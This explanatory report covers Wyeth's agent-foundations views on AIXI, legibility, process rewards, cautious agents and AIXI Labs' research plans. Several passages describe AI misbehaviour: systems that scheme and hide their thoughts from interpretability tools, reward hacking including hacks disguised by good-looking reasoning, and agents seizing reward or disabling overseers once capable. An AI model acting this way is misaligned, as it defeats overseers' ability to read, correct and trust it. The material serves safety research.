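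A commenter on the July 2026 announcement of AIXI Labs argued that the alignment problem is "fundamentally shaped like an assistance game". They said that people send reward as a signal to get the behaviour they want, and that AIXI's formalism leaves this out by treating the signal as the goal. They added that people learn what others want even though they know that everything they see reaches them through their eyes, so a machine that understands its own hardware might do the same. Wyeth's full alignment problem, in which a machine learns a person's preferences, seems to have the same structure, so the commenter's criticism counts against the existing solutions more than against the framing.

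Wyeth uses "legibility" for approaches that try to make an AI system's thoughts readable to people, who could then spot a bad plan and intervene. One is interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, which is common in AI laboratories. Much of modern agent foundations also belongs here, including work on natural abstractions, which are concepts that different minds tend to share because of how the world is organized. If human values were such a concept, engineers might find it inside a trained system and make it the system's goal, a plan John Wentworth calls retargeting the search. Wyeth suspects that even a pointer to the user's preferences may not be that simple.

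Wyeth is interested in legibility because it might let people give a machine much richer feedback than a single number. In activation steering, for example, engineers adjust a network's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a concept. But Wyeth doubts that legibility avoids the core difficulty of alignment. A competent system with bad goals benefits from being hard to read, so small failures of legibility are likely to compound. Training a system against the tools that read it would teach it to hide its thoughts. Researchers can avoid doing this, but the system may still realize on its own that hiding helps.

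Researchers might notice that realization while they can still read the system. They could then return to an earlier version and train again, hoping that the idea doesn't come back, but Wyeth calls this a softer form of training against the tools. Each retry selects for systems that appear not to have the idea, including those that hide it well.

How much this matters depends on how often training produces schemers, systems that secretly work against their overseers, and how often researchers detect them. Suppose that one training run in ten produces a schemer, and that researchers detect nine schemers in ten and retrain whenever they find one. Only about 1% of the systems they accept will be schemers, so retraining helps a great deal. But if nine runs in ten produce schemers, about 47% of the accepted systems will be schemers, and the share rises as detection gets worse. *How AI systems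 are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a later report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that Wyeth's post does not cite, says AISI's pre-release tests found that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Prediction, reward hacking and process rewards

Another way to avoid the problem is to build a system that predicts but does not act. Wyeth's example is Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI". Wyeth suspects that predictive systems are less likely to seriously interfere with their own training, but considers them much less useful. This objection is about usefulness more than safety, and Wyeth had accepted a similar drawback in September 2025 for human copies, which also learn by prediction.

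For systems that act, Wyeth's main example of a machine interfering with its training is reward hacking. A cleaning robot that earns a point whenever a camera shows a tidy room could also earn the point by holding a picture of a tidy room in front of the camera. Wyeth thinks models probably rely on rules of thumb on very short tasks, which is safe only because it is not very powerful. Training on long and varied tasks rewards planning ahead, and better planners are more likely to find the hack. The argument doesn't assume that the system learns to pursue reward, because Wyeth sees little reason for hope in one that learns some stranger goal and performs just as well.

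Wyeth also worries that the idea of a hard core makes a lasting problem look temporary, because the five steps might suggest that the danger ends once the machine has learned to care. If people can shape a machine only by rewarding its behaviour, taking over the reward remains a winning strategy for it however long they stay in control.

Process rewards are an attempt to do better by scoring a model's reasoning as well as its results. In Wyeth's terms, this uses a higher access level than rewarding behaviour alone. At first sight, Wyeth finds it "even more doomed", because good habits of thought may not survive further training or deep reflection.

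They then question that reaction. Process rewards are very hard to study theoretically, but Wyeth says this is not a strong reason to believe they will fail. They add that agent foundations researchers, "including myself", may have dismissed the method too hastily. This concession matters because it separates what theorists can analyse from what works. It also weakens the case for a single hard core, since Wyeth has no theoretical result showing that process rewards run into it.

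Process rewards might help, because a model scored separately on each step of its reasoning gets no reward at one step for preparing to seize the reward later. This holds only if the long-term planning happens in the reasoning itself, not in the process that generates it word by word. But Wyeth doubts that anyone could train a powerful reasoning model by rewarding individual steps alone, and he expects trouble once developers also reward results.

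Suppose a model can earn up to one point for reasoning that looks good and up to one for its result. Honest work might earn 1 + 0.6, an open hack 0 + 1, and a hack disguised by good-looking reasoning 1 + 1, the highest score. But training can reinforce only what a model tries, so experiments would have to show how often models try disguised hacks before honest habits take hold.

### Cautious agents, and Wyeth's final position

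Wyeth does not think safe reinforcement learning is "totally hopeless". Researchers can design limited agents that are pessimistic about actions and situations they haven't explored. Suppose a familiar action reliably earns 2 points, while an untried one has a 95% chance of earning 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. The untried action is worth 4.5 points on average, so an ordinary agent takes it. Because of the possible loss of 100, a pessimistic agent chooses the familiar action or asks a human mentor what to do.

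This protects people only if the agent considers that disabling its overseers might go badly by its own measure. Wyeth also thinks more should be possible, because people somehow grow up to be nice without deferring to others all their lives. Wyeth is interested in combining legibility with corrigibility, and wants to know whether every form of feedback is just a richer kind of reward. If it is, the standard theory of reinforcement learning may already describe the limits of what people can achieve.

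Wyeth ends by saying the argument is less technical than they wanted. Ideally, it would lead to an equation for the trade-off between competence and safety, given some assumptions about legibility. They warn that fully formalizing the hard core may be nearly as hard as solving the problem, to the extent that a formal solution is possible.

By July 2026, AIXI Labs had made cautious agents a central part of its research, drawing on Michael Cohen's safety guarantees for conservative variants of AIXI. The main question is how to teach an agent to act competently and somewhat independently for people "without corrupting the ongoing teaching process". According to the lab's announcement, textbook reinforcement learning can't answer this because it assumes there are no catastrophic traps.

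## Whether a theory of ideal agents can serve deep learning, and in time

Cohen's safety guarantees are theorems about variants of AIXI, but AI companies build neural networks. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, posted in March 2026, Wyeth argued that AIXI and neural networks are closer than they look, and that AIXI is a kind of halfway point between how MIRI and machine-learning researchers think. Wyeth's career gives them a reason to rate the theory highly, and they warned readers about this.

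Part of their evidence is that AIXI has had admirers in machine learning. Shane Legg studied it before co-founding DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has recommended algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of program length behind AIXI, for understanding how networks generalize. Wyeth couldn't think of a high-quality critique from machine learning, but suggested this may be because researchers who don't care about a theory, or haven't heard of it, don't write critiques of it. A few famous admirers are therefore weak evidence. Wyeth's better argument concerns what people can see and change inside an AI system.

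### Access levels

Wyeth thinks every approach to AI safety makes an assumption about this, often without stating it. Wyeth calls the assumption the approach's access level, and it limits which safety measures researchers will think of.

Debate assumes that researchers have very little access to the AI systems and only set their incentives. Two strong systems argue before a weaker judge, and researchers try to design rules under which the judge can provably find the truth if both debaters play as well as possible. Wyeth likes how explicit the assumption about access is, but notes that debate does not focus on systems that learn the wrong lesson from their training.

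Singular learning theory is near the other extreme. Its researchers study the fine structure that forms inside a network during training, and hope to control how the network generalizes, mostly by choosing its training data. Wyeth worries that this is "too zoomed in". Even if researchers knew exactly how data shapes a network, they would still need to know how they wanted it to generalize. They might also have only one attempt, if the system resists correction. Wyeth thinks researchers can tackle many of the core problems only at the coarser level of an agent's predictions, plans and goals.

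Universal AI works at that level. It assumes a predictor that nobody can read, an explicit goal, and a planner that uses both. Suppose the agent is booking a flight, and the predictor gives the cheap flight a 60% chance of arriving on time and the expensive one 90%. Under the goal, an on-time arrival earns 10 points, the cheap fare loses 1 point, and the expensive fare loses 3. The cheap flight averages 5 points and the expensive one 6, so the agent books the expensive one. Engineers can see the 90% estimate, change the goal, or block any plan with more than a 1% chance of disaster, even though they can't see how the predictor arrived at its estimate.

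The theory itself gives a reason not to expect more access. AIXI's explanations are arbitrary programs, and by Rice's theorem no general method can tell what an arbitrary program will do. Even someone with a complete printout of AIXI's beliefs couldn't reliably read them. The printout wouldn't identify people either, because AIXI has no built-in category for them. Wyeth thinks assistance games make this problem easy to overlook because they start with the person and the machine already labeled.

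### How well trained systems fit the picture

Wyeth thinks this picture has proved fairly accurate. A pretrained network gives a probability for each possible next word, which people can read without understanding how the network works, and later training uses rewards. Wyeth also argues that AI is improving itself by speeding up software engineering rather than by rewriting its own mind, which makes some objections about embedded agency less pressing for now.

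But Wyeth admits an important mismatch, because reward training makes high-scoring actions more likely without producing a separate planner. In the flight example, the trained system would book the expensive flight. It might have compared 60% with 90% inside the network, or it might have learned a habit of booking expensive flights, and engineers couldn't easily tell which. Wyeth concedes that universal AI may therefore still overestimate people's access.

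A second mismatch is that a pretrained network predicts text, while AIXI's predictor is scored on what the agent observes next. If someone asks the network what will happen after a booking, it gives the answer a writer would probably have written, which is often, but not always, a good forecast.

Wyeth responds by treating the theory partly as a guide to what safety researchers should want from future machine learning. Engineers might keep a predictive model that people can query, or train a system only on short-term feedback so that it has less reason to plan far ahead. They might also make it cautious in unfamiliar situations. Wyeth calls such advances "miracles" but considers them plausible, unlike finding a clean object labelled "human values" inside a network. But developers would have to want these advances too. Wyeth says that reward training is increasingly the source of most capabilities,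 so developers who relied on a separate predictor instead would give up some of what makes their systems useful.

### Whether a trained system would pursue reward

A commenter who shares Wyeth's enthusiasm for AIXI objected that it doesn't address inner alignment. The formula describes an agent that already has its goal, whereas developers have to produce a goal by training and can't be sure which one they got.

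Wyeth replied first that AIXI has a similar problem. The process that generates its rewards is part of its environment, so it has to learn how that process works. With a bad enough prior, it could keep believing something wildly wrong about what earns reward, which from outside might look like pursuing the wrong goal. Another commenter, whom Wyeth had tagged, said that researchers first described inner misalignment within the AIXI framework, but considered it unlikely in highly advanced agents.

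This answers the charge of blindness but not the harder objection, which Wyeth attributes to the alignment researcher Alex Turner. Turner argues that reward shapes a system without becoming the system's goal. If developers reward a model for code that passes tests, the model becomes more likely to write such code, even if it has no goal of getting reward and no concept of it.

Wyeth thinks this will become less true as training changes. Today's models don't receive rewards while they work for users, but companies want them to keep learning over tasks that last for weeks. A competent system could then probably tell from the updates how well it was doing, and developers might show it the score. Wyeth writes that the question will be whether such systems "listen", and expects that they will, because developers will have rewarded them across a huge variety of tasks and several changes of training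 method, and pursuing reward works in all of them. Networks are dangerous only because they generalize well, and Wyeth argues that a system that generalizes well enough should come to behave something like AIXI.

They describe three ways this could fail:

- **After training ends.** Rewards may no longer change the system in the same way, so what it learned to pursue stops making sense.
- **On reflection.** A system that becomes superintelligent may rethink what it is and stop caring about reward, then earn reward patiently until it has a chance to act against people.
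- **From the start.** The system may always have wanted something that merely went along with reward, and a new year or a strange prompt could separate the two.

By March 2026, after discussions with Cohen, Wyeth took the second and especially the third less seriously than before. They asked why a new date that could break a system's goal wouldn't also break its abilities.

The argument works well against goals that change at an arbitrary point. "Maximize reward" is a shorter instruction than "maximize reward until 2027, then do something else". If the extra clause takes 20 bits, the universal distribution makes the longer goal about a million times less likely, and trained networks may be similarly biased toward simplicity. But some wrong goals are simple. A coding model could learn "make the tests pass", which might be easier to learn than "maximize the number that the training process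 records". Training restores a lost skill because the model scores worse without it, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal that earns full marks.

Varied training helps, because a system whose goal is to pass tests won't earn much reward in a negotiation. But developers can't safely give a system thousands of real opportunities to escape their control, so its behavior in that situation is the hardest to predict from training. Wyeth ends up unsure whether there is a problem here, but adds that nobody should proceed as if there weren't one.

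Winning this argument wouldn't make the system safe. Wyeth says either outcome is dangerous by default, since reward hacking remains a risk. But researchers would know which goal they were dealing with, and AIXI safety research studies the problems that remain in that case.

Wyeth also grants that AIXI makes them think less about giving a system good values and more about control, which means limiting the harm a system can do, whatever its goals. Theorems about AIXI will apply to real systems only in the limit, at best, and only up to constant factors. Suppose a theorem guarantees that an agent will make at most 1,000 serious mistakes about what a person wants. That guarantee is valuable if the person can correct each mistake, but nearly worthless if the first one is permanent. Wyeth therefore prefers to aim for a corrigible system that keeps asking what people want and does little damage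 while it learns.

### AIXI Labs and the step from theorem to product

Four months after that post, AIXI Labs announced a plan to build on this theory. Hutter is research director of AIXI Labs, and Aram Ebtekar is its founding research scientist.

The organisation believes that reward-trained agents which keep learning over long periods "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. It says researchers still need to make this claim more rigorous, and it does not know what path the agents take or how close they get. One open question is how limited computing power changes an agent's preference for simple explanations.

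A commenter on the announcement thought researchers could probably define a sequence of agents that approaches AIXI, but saw little reason to think that popular training methods produce one. Companies reward models on short, separate tasks because people can judge the results, and the commenter expected companies to move to longer tasks only if people could still use reward to convey what they want. If so, commercial pressure might keep useful systems from approaching AIXI.

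Wyeth provisionally takes what AIXI Labs calls the "modest stance", that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. This stance is easier to defend because it doesn't require real systems to converge on AIXI. But it better justifies using AIXI to find problems than to solve them. If researchers can't make an ideal agent safe even when they choose its goal, they have a reason to worry about messier agents. But they would still have to show that a method that works on an ideal agent also works on a neural network.

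Researchers also know little about what AIXI does. Wyeth has pointed out in a short LessWrong post that bad priors rule out most general theorems about its behaviour. One of the few known results is that AIXI won't keep trying an action forever if that action earns the minimum reward.

The lab plans to write safety cases for variants of AIXI and carry them over to agents built on language models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence or proof, that a system is safe under stated conditions. For example, a cautious variant of AIXI can compare all its explanations and ask for help when a plausible one predicts disaster. A language model has no list of explanations to compare, so Wyeth suggests detecting unfamiliar inputs instead, perhaps using a network with several specialised parts. Engineers might treat disagreement between the parts as a warning. But parts that learned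 from the same data may all be confidently wrong, in which case the proof no longer guarantees safety. Experiments would have to show how often this happens.

AIXI Labs advertised for a scientist to run such experiments and to "report honestly" on where the safety measures fail. The scientist would also test whether risk factors predicted by the theory lead language-model agents to deceive people or seek power. The job description says the lab has to build its experimental side almost from scratch.

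One commenter suggested letting a language model propose actions for a small AIXI-like planner and testing safety methods on that. Someone from the lab said they already had a name for roughly this idea, MC-AIXI-LLM. Another reply was that approximations to AIXI were not part of the agenda. When a reader pointed out that any real system has to be an approximation, the lab's side agreed, but said it would not encourage anyone to train language models to be more like AIXI and would, if anything, argue against it. A further reply was that language models are the best known approximation to AIXI and that the lab was trying to explain what they do. These answers are consistent if the lab studies approximations that other people build. They also imply that the lab needs the convergence claim to be at least partly true of those systems.

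Another commenter asked what the lab would do if it discovered something that made AIXI-like agents more capable, given that such agents don't care about people. Someone replied that the worry was "not entirely unfounded", because some would say that people who had thought a lot about AIXI or agent foundations helped build the leading AI companies. They argued that only useless alignment research carries no such risk, and that engineers usually develop capabilities before theorists explain them.

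AIXI Labs gives a different reason for publishing openly. It says there probably isn't enough time left for its research to speed up capabilities. That shortage of time also makes its safety measures less likely to be ready. The announcement acknowledges that success with them seems plausible only if superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy.

### How Wyeth's view of language models changed

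Wyeth had once expected more time. In February 2025 they wrote that language models "have never done anything important", because the models had proved no theorem anyone cared about and had contributed no new insight to science. Demski doubted this and asked LessWrong readers for counterexamples. One reader mentioned DeepMind's FunSearch, in which a language model wrote millions of programs, a few of which solved a problem about arranging points in eight dimensions. Wyeth told another reader that a proof of any open conjecture would be a clear counterexample, as long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose.

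That April, Wyeth wrote that they expected *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, "to start not happening right away". They also bet Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, that the length of tasks AI systems could handle would level off before reaching eight hours.

By mid-2025, Wyeth thought AGI, an AI as generally capable as people, was less than 50% likely within a few years, but likely enough to change how they worked. They decided to release safety research quickly and unpolished, and to give less weight to academic success. This was reasonable even for someone who expected more time, because a paper that takes two years to reach a journal loses much of its value if there is a 30% chance that the systems it is about will arrive first.

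Wyeth was still sceptical of reported AI proofs that autumn. They said that each time, it turned out the model had only checked cases or improved a bound, an expert had done much of the steering, the result wasn't really new, or nobody cared about it. But late in 2025 they wrote that their February account was not holding up very well. They had underestimated models that reason step by step, and their optimism had kept them from seeing how good the companies were at overcoming obstacles. They also wrote that knowing about AIXI may not help much in predicting AI progress. This limits what the theory can do for deep learning, because AIXI describes what very capable agents might eventually be like but not when they will be built.

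Wyeth lost the bet in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, with the caution that the tests contained few very long tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Wyeth now considered very short timelines more likely than not, and turned to research that might give results sooner. In July, AIXI Labs said they were moving away from curiosity-driven agent foundations work.

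Wyeth's doubts that models could do original mathematics had also weakened. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 model had solved an open problem in learning theory without help, and Wyeth wrote that this might be the first time a model had met their standard for having an original insight by itself.

### Whether theory can keep up

Time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the recent pace may have been faster. At two doublings a year, a horizon of 12 hours becomes 192 hours in two years, which is more than a working month. If that pace held, a theorist who began a two-year project when Opus 4.6 came out would finish it when AI systems were far more capable than the ones they had in mind at the start.

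If self-improving AI needs very little theory, as Wyeth suspects, companies are unlikely to wait for theorists. Wyeth has also questioned a claim by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, two MIRI researchers, that someone who can't define the best decision in theory is probably not ready to build systems that look for it in practice. People built today's models without such a definition.

AIXI Labs therefore doesn't rely on finishing the theory. One of its top priorities is to build a stronger scientific case that superintelligence is dangerous, because such a case could persuade governments to pause development. Partial results can help make that case. Wyeth would also prefer people not to build superintelligence for now. In another quick take, they ranked ways to survive the next decade, putting mind uploading first, enhancing human intelligence second, and autonomous superintelligent agents as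 the option to avoid. They complained that the actual plan seems to be roughly the reverse.

The other possibility is to speed up the theory. A LessWrong commenter proposed that safety teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic put significant effort into using AI to scale up the work of theorists such as Kosoy, Demski, Ngo and Wentworth. The commenter wanted them to have, within a year and a half, a mathematical question whose answer would give people real confidence that a system is aligned. The answer might be a theorem showing that a learning system discovers the agents around it and keeps accepting their feedback. A model would write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

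A defender of interpretability in the same discussion was pessimistic about alignment theory because theorists have no superintelligence to test their ideas on. The proposer replied that a good alignment theory should already work on deep learning when the theory comes out. That is a demanding standard for AIXI Labs, which has theorems about ideal agents and is only beginning its experiments on trained ones.

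The GPT-5.2 result makes the proposal more realistic than it was when Wyeth doubted that models could do original mathematics. But GPT-5.2 started from a problem that people had already written down. Nobody has written down the corresponding statement for corrigibility, and Lean can't check whether a theorem describes the safety people need. The proposer saw part of this difficulty and wanted models to search only a set of theorems small enough for people to recognize the right one.
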